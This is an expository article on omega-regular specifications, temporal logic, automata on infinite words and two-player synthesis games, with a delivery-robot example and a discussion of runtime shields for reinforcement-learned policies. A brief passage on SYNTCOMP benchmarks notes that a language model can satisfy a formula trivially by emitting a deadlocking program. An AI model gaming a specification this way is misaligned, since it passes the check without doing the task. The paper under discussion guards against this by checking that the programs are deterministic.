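# Omega-regular specifications, infinite games and shields for learned agents

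## Learned agents, endless runs and the question of who chooses the next step

An omega-regular specification describes which endless runs of a system are acceptable, in a form that a finite automaton can check. Omega stands for an infinite sequence, and "regular" is the automata theory term for what a machine with finitely many states can recognise. These specifications suit systems with no natural end, such as operating systems, lift controllers and delivery robots. Such systems have no final output to judge, so a requirement has to cover the whole run. A delivery robot, for example, might be required never to fall and to keep delivering for ever.

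The theory built on these specifications treats the system and its surroundings as two players who take turns. A correct program is then a strategy that wins whatever the surroundings do. The theory grew out of circuit design in the 1950s, and researchers now apply it to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. This training gives no guarantee about anything the reward doesn't measure. One remedy is a shield, a component that blocks, replaces or reweights the agent's choices while the agent runs.

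### Policies and Markov decision processes

The usual model of a learned agent's world is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and each action available there. A run is an endless sequence of states and actions q₀ a₀ q₁ a₁ q₂ …, in which every next state has positive probability given the state and action before it. A history is a finite initial piece of a run.

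A policy is a rule for picking the next action. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes a history and returns a probability distribution over the actions available in the history's last state. This definition allows randomness, which matters because modern learning algorithms typically produce random policies. It also allows memory, since the choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. Many learned policies look only at the current state, but some requirements can't be met without memory.

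### The delivery robot

Take a robot that starts at a depot and has to deliver to a goal again and again.

| State | What the robot can do | Where it may be next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D (depot) | wait, short way, long way, stairs | D, C, L, S respectively |
| C (corridor on the short way) | go on | G or D |
| L (long way) | go on | G |
| S (stairs) | go on | G or P |
| G (goal) | go back | D |
| P (pit) | nothing useful | P |

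The requirement is "never P, and G infinitely often". The robot has a real choice only at D. At C the outcome depends on whether there is a crowd in the corridor, and at S on whether a step is loose. The table gives no probabilities for these two states, and much of what follows depends on whether anyone can supply them.

### Specifications, safety and liveness

Mathematically, the requirement is a set of runs. Engineers usually write such sets in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula language for runs. Of its two main operators, □φ means that φ always holds from now on, and ◇φ means that φ holds at some point from now on. Nesting them gives the two patterns that only endless runs have. The formula □◇φ means that φ holds infinitely often (at every moment, another φ still lies ahead), and ◇□φ means that from some point on φ always holds. The operator "until" expresses order. For example,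 "not S until G" means that the robot stays off the stairs until its first delivery, and that this delivery does happen. In this notation the robot's requirement is □¬P ∧ □◇G.

A three-state automaton can check this requirement. It reads the states of the run one by one. Reading P sends it to "failed", where it stays. Otherwise, it moves to "delivered" when it reads G and to "pending" when it reads anything else. It accepts a run exactly if it visits "delivered" infinitely often. Every LTL formula has an automaton of this general kind and is therefore an omega-regular specification. Requirements that need unbounded counting are not omega-regular. For example, no finite automaton could check that the robot waits one step before its first delivery, two before its second, three before its third and so on for ever.

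The robot's requirement combines a safety property and a liveness property. "Never P" is a safety property because some finite history is enough to prove any violation, here D S P. "G infinitely often" is a liveness property, which no finite history can refute. A robot that has waited at D for a million steps may still set off and keep delivering forever. Anand and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to enforcing liveness at runtime, since an observer only ever has a finite history. One way around it is to require something stronger, such as "G at least once in every ten steps". This is a safety property, because ten steps without G refute it, but someone then has to justify the choice of ten.

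This classification considers all sequences of states, including those that the robot's map rules out. If any sequence were allowed, the history D S P could continue with G, D, L, G and so on, so it would not rule out repeated visits to G. On the actual map, however, P has no exit. A robot that enters P can make no more deliveries, so it violates both halves of the requirement at once. "Never P" is therefore redundant on this map, though it would matter if the robot could leave the pit. More generally, a liveness requirement can rule out steps that no one has listed as forbidden, and finding those steps requires knowledge of the map.

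### Who decides at the corridor

If the robot always takes the short way, whether it meets the requirement depends on who or what chooses the next state at C.

Suppose first, as a worst case, that an adversary decides when the corridor pushes the robot back. The run D C D C … is then possible and never reaches G, so the short way guarantees only that the robot stays out of the pit. Always taking the long way produces the single run D L G D L G …, which satisfies the requirement. A strategy is *surely* winning if every run it allows satisfies the specification, so always taking the long way is surely winning.

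Now let C be a fair coin. The chance that the robot fails k times in a row is (1/2)ᵏ, which goes to zero, so the robot reaches G with probability 1. The same argument applies after each delivery, and infinitely many events of probability 1, taken one after another, together still have probability 1. The short way is now *almost-surely* winning. It is still not surely winning, because the run D C D C … remains possible, though it has probability zero. Doyen and Guha (2026), in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, illustrate the same gap with a network that loses each message with a fixed probability p. Resending a message until it arrives works almost surely, because the chance of k losses in a row, pᵏ, goes to zero.

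The exact bias of the coin doesn't affect this result. If each attempt at the corridor succeeded with probability 1/1000, the short way would still win almost surely, although a delivery would take a thousand attempts on average instead of two. The argument does require the probability to stay fixed. If the corridor gradually became blocked, so that successive attempts succeeded with probability 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the robot would stay stuck forever with probability 1/2. An MDP with finitely many states and fixed probabilities rules this out by assumption, and whoever built the model has to judge whether that assumption suits a real corridor.

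The third sense of winning is *quantitative*: the specification holds with at least a given probability. Suppose the stairs drop the robot into the pit once in a hundred trips on average. A robot that takes the stairs every time will eventually fall with probability 1. A robot that takes them once, and the long way ever after, meets the requirement with probability 0.99. With a threshold of 0.95, it can take the stairs five times in its whole life (0.99⁵ is about 0.951) but not six (about 0.941). To use that allowance, it has to remember how many times it has taken them, so this is a small example of a requirement where memory helps. The allowance depends on the exact probabilities, and a designer who gets the chance of a fall wrong by a factor of two will also get the allowance wrong.

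A designer can also mix the senses. With a coin at C, the robot that always takes the short way avoids the pit surely and delivers infinitely often almost surely. For many purposes it is sensible to ask that the hard constraint hold without exception and the rest hold with probability 1. Doyen and Guha study such combinations in games that contain both an opponent and chance. In some cases, even without an opponent, only a strategy with infinite memory achieves both parts.

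### Checking, constructing and correcting

Given a specification and a learned policy, there are three different jobs one might take on.

Verification determines whether a given policy meets the specification, and with what probability. Fixing the policy removes the choices from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, whose probabilities a program can compute. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) did this for a neural network trained to order blood platelets, which expire within about five days. Within 200 steps, the policy had a 2.9% probability of running out of stock and a 1.1% probability of filling the inventory, which could lead to waste. Unlike estimates from simulation, these figures are exact, but only for the model of demand and supply and for 200 steps. If the risk of a shortage over each further 200 steps never fell below some fixed positive amount, a shortage would eventually occur with probability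 1.

For the robot, the finite and the endless question can have very different answers. If its policy takes the long way nine times in ten and the stairs once in ten, and the stairs still carry a one-in-a-hundred chance of a fall, the risk per trip is one in a thousand. A test of a hundred trips then ends without a fall about 90% of the time, but the probability that the policy meets the requirement forever is zero.

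Synthesis ignores the learned policy and constructs a strategy that meets the specification, or proves that none exists. For the robot, that strategy is to always take the long way. This is correct but may be slow, because the specification sets no requirement on speed. The learned policy may contain a good deal of information about when the short way is better, all of which synthesis discards.

Shielding keeps the policy and corrects it as it runs. According to Anand and colleagues, a shield treats the policy as a black box and should interfere only where the run would otherwise violate the specification. For the policy just described, a shield could remove the stairs as an option and give their probability to the long way. A policy that always waits at D is harder to correct because no single wait violates the specification. The shield has to start steering it away from waiting at some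 point, but the specification doesn't fix when. This is one reason most shields for already trained policies have handled only safety.

The three jobs also need different information. To compute a probability, the verifier needs both the policy and the transition probabilities. The shields of Anand and colleagues need only the map of which states can follow which and the policy's proposed distribution at each step.

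### From Church's problem to strategies

Synthesis is much older than reinforcement learning. At a 1957 summer institute on symbolic logic at Cornell, the logician Alonzo Church asked how to take a requirement written in a logical language and either find a circuit that satisfies it or determine that none exists. The circuit receives an endless stream of input bits and must answer each one immediately, before seeing the next.

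*Church's Problem and a Tour through Automata Theory* (Thomas, 2008) gives a small instance with three conditions. Whenever the input is 1, the output must be 1. The output must never be 0 twice in a row. If the input contains infinitely many 0s, the output must too. A circuit that always outputs 1 meets the first two conditions but fails the third if 0s keep arriving, much like a robot that stays safe by never leaving the depot. A two-state machine meets all three conditions by outputting 1 when the input is 1 and the opposite of its own last output when the input is 0.

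J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber found the general solution, which they circulated as a technical report, *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies* (1967), and published in a journal as Büchi and Landweber (1969). The report explains that the difficulty was recognizing when no solution exists. Researchers could already check whether a given finite automaton meets a given requirement, so they could find a solution, if one existed, by checking finite automata one by one. If none existed, the search would run forever and they would never find out.

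The solution was to treat the requirement as a game, an idea that Büchi and Landweber credit to Robert McNaughton. One player supplies the inputs, the other supplies the outputs, and the second player wins if the two streams together satisfy the requirement. Büchi and Landweber proved that in every such game one of the players has a winning strategy that a finite automaton can carry out. So if no circuit can satisfy the requirement, a single finite automaton can choose inputs that defeat every circuit. A search through the candidate automata for both players must therefore end. Their proof also gives a method for constructing the winner's automaton.

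For some decades, computer scientists put more effort into checking programs than into constructing them. Wolfgang Thomas, in *On the synthesis of strategies in infinite games* (1995), argued that constructing them was better, since a program constructed from its specification needs no separate check. He modeled the program and its environment as two players on a graph whose states are divided between them, and presented a new way to construct winning strategies.

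The argument is strong when the specification contains everything the designer cares about. People usually train a policy because they want something the specification leaves out, such as a robot that is quick, gentle or cheap to run, and they can express this only through a reward. Shielding applies Thomas's point to the part of the task that can be written down and leaves the rest to learning. It also inherits the difficulties that Thomas pointed out in 1995. A designer who starts from a formula has to convert it into an automaton and a game graph, then convert the graph into a strategy, and he considered both conversions often impractical.

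## From a specification to a game graph

To convert a formula into a game, a program first translates the formula into an automaton that reads infinite runs. It then makes the automaton deterministic, which takes most of the computation, and combines it with a model of what the system and its environment can do. This produces a graph on which two players take turns. Each state has a number, called a colour, and the winner depends on which colours recur infinitely often.

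### Automata on infinite words

An automaton on infinite words has finitely many states, a starting state and a rule for moving between states when it reads a letter. For an LTL formula, a letter is the list of basic facts that hold at one moment, such as "a request arrives" or "the robot is at G". An ordinary automaton accepts a finite word according to the state it ends in, but an infinite word has no last state, so acceptance depends on which states the automaton visits infinitely often.

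The simplest rule of this kind is the Büchi condition, which requires that some state from a given set recurs. Take the requirement "every request is eventually followed by a delivery", or □(r → ◇d). Two states are enough to check it:

| State | On a request without a delivery | On a delivery | On neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing pending (start) | something pending | nothing pending | nothing pending |
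| something pending | something pending | nothing pending | something pending |

The automaton accepts if it is in the state "nothing pending" infinitely often. If a request is never followed by a delivery, the automaton stays in "something pending" forever and rejects. Otherwise it always returns to "nothing pending" and accepts. One delivery clears all earlier requests. A delivery at the same moment as a request also counts, because ◇d includes the present.

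This automaton is deterministic, since each state has exactly one move for each letter. Some omega-regular specifications have no deterministic Büchi automaton, and the standard example is "eventually always a", or ◇□a. If a deterministic Büchi automaton recognized this formula, it would accept the word in which a holds at every step, so it would visit an accepting state at some point. If a fails once right after that visit and then always holds, the new word still satisfies the formula, so the automaton must visit an accepting state again after the failure. We can add another failure after that visit and repeat the process forever. Because the automaton is deterministic, changing later letters doesn't change its earlier moves, so all these visits belong to a single run. That run visits accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton accepts a word in which a fails infinitely often, which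 is a contradiction.

A parity condition with two colours solves the problem. The automaton moves to a state of colour 0 whenever a holds and to a state of colour 1 whenever a fails, and it accepts if the highest colour seen infinitely often is even. That colour is 1 if a fails infinitely often and 0 otherwise, so the automaton accepts exactly when a fails only finitely often. With enough colours, deterministic parity automata can recognise every omega-regular specification.

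### Why the automaton's choices matter in a game

A nondeterministic automaton may have several moves for the same letter, and it accepts a word if at least one of its runs meets the acceptance condition. This lets a Büchi automaton check ◇□a after all. It starts in a state "undecided", where it can stay on any letter. On reading a, it can also move to the accepting state "settled", where it stays as long as a holds. If a fails there, the automaton has no move and that run ends. A word satisfies the formula exactly if some run moves to "settled" and stays there forever.

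A nondeterministic automaton's choices can depend on the whole word, but in a game the word is produced step by step, and one of the players has to make those choices before seeing the rest. For example, every run satisfies the requirement "from some point on the corridor is always clear, or it is crowded infinitely often". A nondeterministic automaton for it might start in "undecided" and at any moment move either to "settled", which checks that the corridor stays clear, or to a second part, which checks that crowds keep coming back. Suppose the robot makes the automaton's choices and the environment controls the crowds. If the robot moves to "settled", the environment sends one crowd. If it moves to the second part, the environment sends no more crowds. If it stays in "undecided" forever, the automaton doesn't accept. The robot therefore loses the game, even though it can't violate the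 requirement. Giving the automaton's choices to the environment is no better, since the environment could then stay in "undecided" forever.

A deterministic automaton has no choices to assign, so every run of the system corresponds to exactly one run of the automaton. A game needs slightly less than this. It needs only a rule that makes the automaton's choices from the letters read so far and produces an accepting run on every word the automaton accepts. Automata with such a rule are called history-deterministic, or good for games. The two-state automaton for ◇□a has no such rule. If a keeps holding, any rule must eventually move to "settled", and if a fails immediately afterwards, the run ends, even if a then holds forever.

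### Determinisation and its price

For automata on finite words, the usual way to remove the choices is to track the set of all states the automaton could be in. On infinite words this loses information. For example, when the automaton for ◇□a reads a word in which a alternately holds and fails, the set after each a is {undecided, settled}, so it contains the accepting state "settled" infinitely often. But each visit to "settled" belongs to a different run, which ends one step later, and the automaton rejects the word. A correct construction has to record whether a single run keeps returning to accepting states.

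Shmuel Safra found an efficient way to do this in 1988, using trees of state sets instead of single sets. His construction turns a Büchi automaton with n states into a deterministic automaton with roughly 2^(n log n) states. Nir Piterman (2006) changed the construction so that it produces a parity automaton directly, with fewer states. The nondeterministic automaton can already be exponentially larger than the formula, so the deterministic one can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

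Some formulas need that many states. Suppose a robot scans a series of parcel codes, each n bits long, then a marker and one last code. The requirement is that the last code also appeared before the marker. An LTL formula whose length grows with the square of n can express this. A deterministic automaton must store which codes have appeared by the time it reaches the marker, because any two different sets of codes require different verdicts on some last code. There are 2ⁿ codes and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) sets, each of which needs its own state. For five-bit codes, that is about 4.3 billion states.

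Later translations build a deterministic automaton from the formula without Safra's trees. The basic idea is to label each state with the formula that the rest of the word must satisfy. For □(r → ◇d), a letter leaves the formula unchanged unless it contains a request without a delivery. The rest of the word must then satisfy ◇d ∧ □(r → ◇d), until a delivery removes ◇d. These two formulas label the two states in the table above. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) base their LTL synthesis tool, *SemML 2.0*, on a translation of this kind and credit such translations with reviving practical interest in automata-based synthesis.

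For nested formulas the label alone doesn't settle what has to recur. Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, describe the normal form that the best tools use for this, in a version by Esparza, Rubio and Sickert (2024). It distinguishes cases by what happens in the long run. Take "at some point a mechanic services the robot, and from then on, at every moment, the robot is parked or a delivery still lies ahead", which is ◇(s ∧ □(p ∨ ◇d)). If deliveries never stop, a delivery always lies ahead, and the formula reduces to ◇s. If they do stop, the robot has to be parked forever from some point after the service, and "parked or a delivery ahead" has to hold until then. The formula is therefore equivalent to

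(□◇d ∧ ◇s) ∨ ◇(s ∧ ((p ∨ ◇d) until □p)).

Each part now alternates between "at some point" and "always" at most once, and a simple deterministic automaton can check that part. Running these automata side by side gives a deterministic automaton for the whole formula. Its acceptance condition is a Boolean combination of requirements that certain states be visited infinitely often or only finitely often.

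The joint automaton is still doubly exponential in the length n of the formula, even though the number of cases can grow exponentially with n and each part can need a doubly exponential automaton. Running automata in parallel multiplies their sizes, which adds their exponents. Ignoring constants, 2ⁿ automata with 2^(2ⁿ) states each have 2^(2ⁿ · 2ⁿ) = 2^(2^(2n)) joint states.

No algorithm can avoid this doubly exponential running time in general. *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) credits Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner (1989) with the proof that LTL synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time. This means that a doubly exponential algorithm exists and that every problem with such an algorithm reduces to LTL synthesis. Every tool will therefore fail on some formulas. But the result describes the worst case and measures running time by the length of the formula, so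 synthesis may still be easy for a robot with a large map and a short requirement.

### Thomas's game graph

The players move on a game graph, which Thomas defines as a tuple (Q, Q₀, Q₁, A, δ, Ω). Q is a finite or countable set of states, divided into Q₀, where player 0 moves, and Q₁, where player 1 moves. Player 0 stands for the program and player 1 for its environment. A is a finite set of actions. The transition function δ maps a state and an action to the next state, and it is partial because some actions may be unavailable in some states. Every state must have at least one available action, so a play can always continue. Ω is the acceptance component, which specifies the states that matter for winning. It may be one set F of states, a list of sets, or a sequence of pairs of sets.

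Thomas also requires the players to alternate strictly. The robot's map breaks this rule because D is a robot state and waiting there leads straight back to D. Routing the wait through an extra environment state whose only exit is to D fixes this without changing who wins, so authors often drop the requirement.

The winning condition says which plays player 0 wins. Thomas starts with four conditions on a single set F and then adds two that are more general:

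| Condition | Player 0 wins if | Example for the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach F | the play visits F at least once | deliver once |
| Stay in F | the play never leaves F | never enter P |
| Finally stay in F | from some point on, the play never leaves F | park at D for good |
| F infinitely often | the play keeps returning to F | keep delivering |
| Rabin, with pairs (E₁, F₁), …, (Eₘ, Fₘ) | for some k, the play visits Fₖ infinitely often and Eₖ only finitely often | keep delivering and eventually give up the stairs |
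| Muller, with a list of sets | the states that recur form exactly one of the listed sets | end up using only the long way |

The first four conditions match four classes of properties that Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli distinguished in 1990: guarantee, safety, persistence and recurrence. Boolean combinations of persistence and recurrence properties include every property that LTL can express, which makes the normal form possible. Rabin and Muller conditions cover every omega-regular specification, provided the game graph is first combined with a suitable automaton.

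A parity condition is a Rabin condition whose sets are nested, E₁ ⊂ F₁ ⊂ E₂ ⊂ F₂ and so on. Thomas calls it the Rabin chain condition. Player 0 wins if the smallest set that the play visits infinitely often is one of the F's and loses if it is one of the E's. In the translation into colours, states in the smallest sets get the highest colours. A state's colour is even if the state first appears in an F and odd otherwise.

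The robot needs only one pair, with E₁ empty and F₁ = {G}. G gets colour 2 and every other state gets colour 1:

| State | Who moves | Next states | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | robot | D, C, L, S | 1 |
| C | environment | G, D | 1 |
| L | either (one exit) | G | 1 |
| S | environment | G, P | 1 |
| G | either (one exit) | D | 2 |
| P | either (one exit) | P | 1 |

If the robot keeps reaching G, the highest recurring colour is 2 and the robot wins. If it waits forever, keeps failing in the corridor or falls into the pit, the highest recurring colour is 1 and the robot loses. The pit needs no colour of its own because it has no exit. A Muller condition for the same requirement is longer because it must list all seven sets of states that can recur together with G. Each set contains D, G and at least one of C, L and S.

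### Combining the automaton with the map

One can colour the robot's map directly because each place on it determines the automaton's verdict. For requirements that depend on what happened earlier, one builds the product of the map and the automaton, whose states are pairs (q, s) of a map state q and an automaton state s. When a player moves from q to q′, the automaton reads the facts that hold at q′ and moves from s to s′, so the game goes to (q′, s′). The map component determines whose turn it is, and the automaton component determines the colour. Because the automaton is deterministic, every run on the map corresponds to exactly one play of the product.

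Suppose, for example, that requests can arrive when the robot returns from G. The environment then chooses between D and a new state R, which is the depot with a fresh request and has the same exits as D. The requirement is now only □(r → ◇d), with a delivery at each visit to G, so the two-state automaton applies. Pairs with nothing pending get colour 2, and pairs with something pending get colour 1. Seven map states and two automaton states make fourteen pairs, but play can reach only twelve. It never reaches (R, nothing pending) or (G, something pending), because arriving at R always opens a request and arriving at G always closes one.

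In this product, (L, nothing pending) and (L, something pending) are different game positions, although the robot is in the same place in both. A strategy that depends only on the current pair can therefore keep the robot at the depot when nothing is pending and send it out when something is. On the map alone, this strategy would need one bit of memory, which the automaton supplies in the product.

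The product also reveals a mistake in the requirement. The pair (P, nothing pending) has colour 2. A robot that falls into the pit between requests never receives another one, so it meets the specification. The formula □(r → ◇d) allows this, so the designer has to add "never P", which was redundant in the original requirement.

In many synthesis problems, as in Church's problem, the designer supplies no game graph, only a formula and a division of its atomic propositions into inputs and outputs. The automaton for the formula then serves as the game graph, with each state split into a position where the environment moves, followed by positions where the system moves.

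### Specifications that no system can meet

A specification is realisable if player 0 has a winning strategy from the starting state. This is stronger than consistency, which only requires that some run satisfy the specification. Suppose the system controls a light and the environment sends requests. The system can turn the light on exactly one step after each request by storing whether a request has just arrived. But no strategy can guarantee that the light is on exactly one step before each request. Many runs satisfy this second specification, but the environment can always violate it by sending a request exactly when the light was off one step earlier.

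When a specification is unrealisable, the environment has a winning strategy, and that strategy explains the failure. For example, closing the long way on the robot's map makes "G infinitely often" unrealisable. The environment wins by pushing the robot back whenever it tries the corridor and loosening a step whenever it tries the stairs. A designer who sees this strategy may well object that no corridor would push the robot back every time. Křetínský and colleagues built their tool to output such counterexamples because other programs use them to correct a specification step by step.

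The usual correction is to add an assumption about the environment, which changes the specification to "if the assumption holds, then the requirement holds". A poorly chosen assumption can make this specification trivial. Suppose the designer assumes that the corridor lets the robot through infinitely often. Getting through the corridor means reaching G, so every run satisfies the new specification. Even a robot that waits at D forever satisfies it, because staying away from the corridor makes the assumption false.

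A better assumption is that *if* the robot enters the corridor infinitely often, it gets through infinitely often. If the robot waits at D forever, the assumption now holds but the requirement isn't met, so the robot loses. It wins by always taking the short way. Only the environment can break this assumption, because the corridor has to let the robot through only if the robot keeps trying. The assumption resembles the coin in the probabilistic version of the example, but it doesn't require any probabilities.

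### GR(1)

Generalised reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a restricted form of specification built around such assumptions:

□◇A₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Aₘ → □◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Gₙ.

The sets Aᵢ are the assumptions and the sets Gⱼ are the guarantees. If the play visits every Aᵢ infinitely often, it must also visit every Gⱼ infinitely often.

This form needs only a small automaton with two counters. One counter advances through the guarantees G₁ to Gₙ as each is met in turn, then starts again. The other does the same for the assumptions. Completing a round of guarantees gives colour 2, completing only a round of assumptions gives colour 1, and every other step gives colour 0. If the guarantee rounds never stop, the highest recurring colour is 2 and the system wins. If they stop but the assumption rounds continue forever, it is 1 and the system loses. If both stop, it is 0 and the system wins because the environment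 broke an assumption. Ten assumptions and ten guarantees give a hundred counter settings, and with three colours for each, the automaton has at most three hundred states. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes the improvement over general LTL synthesis as exponential.

The restriction excludes some useful specifications, such as the better assumption about the corridor. That assumption also holds if the robot eventually stops trying, and no deterministic Büchi automaton can express "eventually always".

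Krishna and colleagues also list three defects of the standard approach, using the example of a vacuum cleaning robot that must visit every room infinitely often, provided that every door opens infinitely often. First, the robot can stand next to a door and block it, so that the assumption fails and the robot wins without cleaning. This is the same trick as waiting at the depot, except that the robot now actively interferes. Second, a single door that stays shut releases the robot from all its duties, including visiting rooms it could still reach. Third, an adversarial environment can open each door while the robot is far away and close it as the robot arrives, so the assumption holds but does not help the robot.

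Earlier researchers addressed the blocked door with *graceful* strategies, which leave the environment a way to fulfil all the assumptions at every point in play, so the robot cannot block a door forever. For the door that stays shut, others used *robust* strategies, which keep as many guarantees as possible when some assumptions fail. Krishna and colleagues report that combining the two in the obvious way takes doubly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees, which loses the advantage of GR(1). They therefore adapt the strategy at runtime to the assumptions that the environment fulfils.

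### LTL on finite traces

Another way to reduce computation is to use LTLf, which has the syntax of LTL but interprets formulas over finite runs. This suits tasks that end, such as a single delivery. An ordinary automaton on finite words can then check the formula. A program can determinise such an automaton by tracking sets of states, then reduce the result to a unique smallest version. Deterministic automata on infinite words have no such canonical form. LTLf synthesis still has a bad worst case, but Weinhuber and colleagues note that its performance is approaching that of model checking, the automatic verification of finished designs, which industry already uses.

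On finite runs, however, the patterns that make endless runs interesting are no longer distinct. "At every moment, G holds now or later" is true exactly when G holds in the last state, and so is "eventually always G". A robot that delivers once and then stops would satisfy both.

A recent extension, LTLf+, brings these patterns back by describing the finite beginnings of an endless run. It can require an LTLf formula to hold for some beginning, for every beginning, for infinitely many beginnings, or for all but finitely many. "Infinitely many beginnings end in G" is again the robot's requirement. Researchers already knew that LTLf+ can express everything LTL can, but they had no translation from LTL to LTLf+. Weinhuber and colleagues give one, which takes linear time once the LTL formula is in normal form. The route from LTL to an automaton through LTLf+ is still doubly exponential, so any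 gain over existing tools has to come from minimising the automata along the way.

### What current tools can solve

The annual Reactive Synthesis Competition, SYNTCOMP, tests how well these methods work in practice. In its LTL tracks, a tool receives a formula whose propositions are divided into inputs and outputs. It must decide whether the specification is realisable and, in the synthesis track, also construct a circuit. Strix won the LTL tracks every year from its publication in 2018 until it stopped taking part in 2023. Schmitt and colleagues report that ltlsynt won in 2025, solving 1,297 of 1,586 instances to SemML's 1,295.

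The gap of two instances says little about the tools. Křetínský and colleagues report that new benchmarks in 2025 had triggered a crash in SemML that was trivial to fix. They reran the tools themselves on 1,585 benchmarks from the 2025 set, with 30 minutes for each:

| Tool | Decided realisability | Built a state machine | Built a circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
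| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

The developers measured their own tool, although they used public benchmarks and published their data. The differences between the tools are also larger than they look, because only about 530 of the benchmarks distinguish them. All the tools solved 924 others in under ten seconds, and none solved another 128 within the limit.

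Strix and SemML do well partly because they rarely build the whole automaton. They construct part of it, check whether that part is enough to determine the winner of the game, and continue only if it isn't. SemML uses machine learning to choose which part to construct next. A poor choice slows SemML down but can't lead to a wrong answer, because the program that solves the game doesn't rely on the prediction.

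Schmitt and colleagues skipped the automaton and the game by giving each specification to a large language model. They asked it for a circuit in the hardware language Verilog, or for an environment strategy if the specification was unrealisable. A model checker checked each answer and returned a counterexample if it was wrong. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 instances at the first attempt and 1,467, or 92%, after two rounds of corrections. It solved 123 with its reasoning switched off.

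This beats the 2025 competition results clearly and SemML 2.0 by a smaller margin, though the two experiments used different hardware and limits. The researchers removed names and comments from the specifications, but the benchmarks are public, and the models may have been trained on some of them. If the language model finds no correct answer, one may still exist, whereas a complete algorithm for solving the game will determine whether one exists, given enough time and memory.

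*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) points out that a language model can satisfy a formula trivially with a program that deadlocks, since such a program has no endless runs and so none that violate the specification. The paper therefore also verifies that the programs are deterministic. Thomas's definition of a game graph rules out deadlock by requiring every state to have at least one action.

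## Forcing a visit once, for ever, or again and again

Solving a game means finding the system's winning region, which is the set of states from which it can win, and a strategy that wins from those states. If the winning condition concerns a single set of states, a program can find the region by repeating one operation, which takes a set of states and works out where the system could have been one move earlier.

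### One move back

The controllable predecessor of a set X, written CPre(X), contains the states from which the system can make sure that the next state is in X. In Thomas's notation, where Q₀ holds the system's states and Q₁ the environment's,

CPre(X) = {q ∈ Q₀ : some edge from q leads into X} ∪ {q ∈ Q₁ : every edge from q leads into X}.

At a system state, one edge into X is enough because the system chooses which edge to take. At an environment state, every edge has to lead into X because an adversary would take any edge that doesn't.

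On the robot's map, with an adversary at the corridor C and the stairs S, CPre({G}) is just {L}. It excludes C because the environment can send the robot back to D, and S because the environment can loosen a step. CPre({G, D}) contains C, since both exits from C lead into {G, D}.

### Reaching a state once

To find where the system can force a visit to a set F, start with F and keep adding controllable predecessors:

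W₀ = F, Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ CPre(Wᵢ).

The set Wᵢ contains the states from which the system can force a visit to F within i moves. The sets only grow, so on a graph with n states they stop changing after at most n rounds. The final set is the attractor of F, written Attr(F).

For the robot and F = {G}, round 1 adds L, whose only exit is G. Round 2 adds D, which has an edge to L. Round 3 adds C, because both of its exits are now in the set. Round 4 adds nothing, because S still has its exit to the pit and P leads only to itself.

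The rank of a state is the round in which it enters the set, so G has rank 0, L has 1, D has 2 and C has 3. The system wins by always moving to a state of lower rank. It can do this from any system state outside F, because such a state enters the set only when it has an edge to a state already there. Every edge from an environment state outside F also leads to a lower rank. The rank therefore falls with each move, and the play reaches F after at most as many moves as the starting rank. The robot's only real decision is at D, where it takes the long way.

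The robot can stay inside the attractor forever without reaching G. Waiting at D keeps the rank at 2, and the short way raises it to 3. Both moves stay inside the attractor, and the robot could repeat either of them forever.

The strategy needs no memory because the rank depends only on the current state. Thomas represents such a strategy as part of the game graph in which each system state keeps one edge. For the robot, this means deleting three of the four edges at D. The same reduced graph works from every state in the attractor.

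The environment wins from every state outside the attractor. A system state outside has no edge into the attractor, since one such edge would have brought the state in, and an environment state outside has at least one edge that stays outside. The environment can therefore keep the play outside forever, so it never reaches F, which lies inside the attractor. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) uses the term "closed set" for a region that one player cannot leave in this way. The argument holds against every system strategy, including those that remember the whole history, so memory would not enlarge the system's winning region.

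It follows that, from each state, one of the players has a winning strategy. Games with this property are called determined. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that a far larger class of infinite games is determined, which Thomas calls a deep result. For reachability games, the attractor construction is enough to prove determinacy, and it gives both players' strategies.

### Linear running time

Re-examining the whole graph in every round takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of edges. The lecture notes *Automata and Reactive Systems* give a faster method, which searches backwards from F and keeps a counter for each environment state. The counter starts at the state's number of exits and falls by one whenever the search finds an exit that leads into the attractor. An environment state joins the attractor when its counter reaches zero, while a system state joins as soon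 as the search reaches it. On the robot's map, the counters of C and S both start at 2. Adding G lowers both to 1, and adding D lowers C's counter to 0 but leaves S's at 1.

This method looks at each edge at most once, so it takes O(|Q| + |E|) time for |Q| states and |E| edges. Grädel notes in *Logic and Games* that deciding the winner of such a game is P-complete, meaning that every problem with a polynomial-time algorithm reduces to it. Most researchers therefore doubt that parallel computers could make deciding the winner dramatically faster in general.

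A linear-time algorithm can still be slow if the graph has many edges. In *Rabin Games Revisited*, Di Stasio and Vardi (2026) use a version of the game in which both players choose an action at every state, the system first. A state is a controllable predecessor of X if the system has an action for which every reply leads into X. If the actions are settings of ten output bits and ten input bits, each state has 2¹⁰ · 2¹⁰ transitions, or about a million. Di Stasio and Vardi note that recent tools therefore list the states individually but represent the actions symbolically, with formulas.

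### Staying safe forever

In a safety game the system must never leave a set A of safe states. The environment is therefore playing a reachability game whose target is the set of unsafe states. A program can solve the safety game by computing the environment's attractor of that target and removing it. The players' roles in the definition of CPre are swapped, so an environment state joins the attractor if some outgoing edge leads into it, and a system state joins only if every outgoing edge does.

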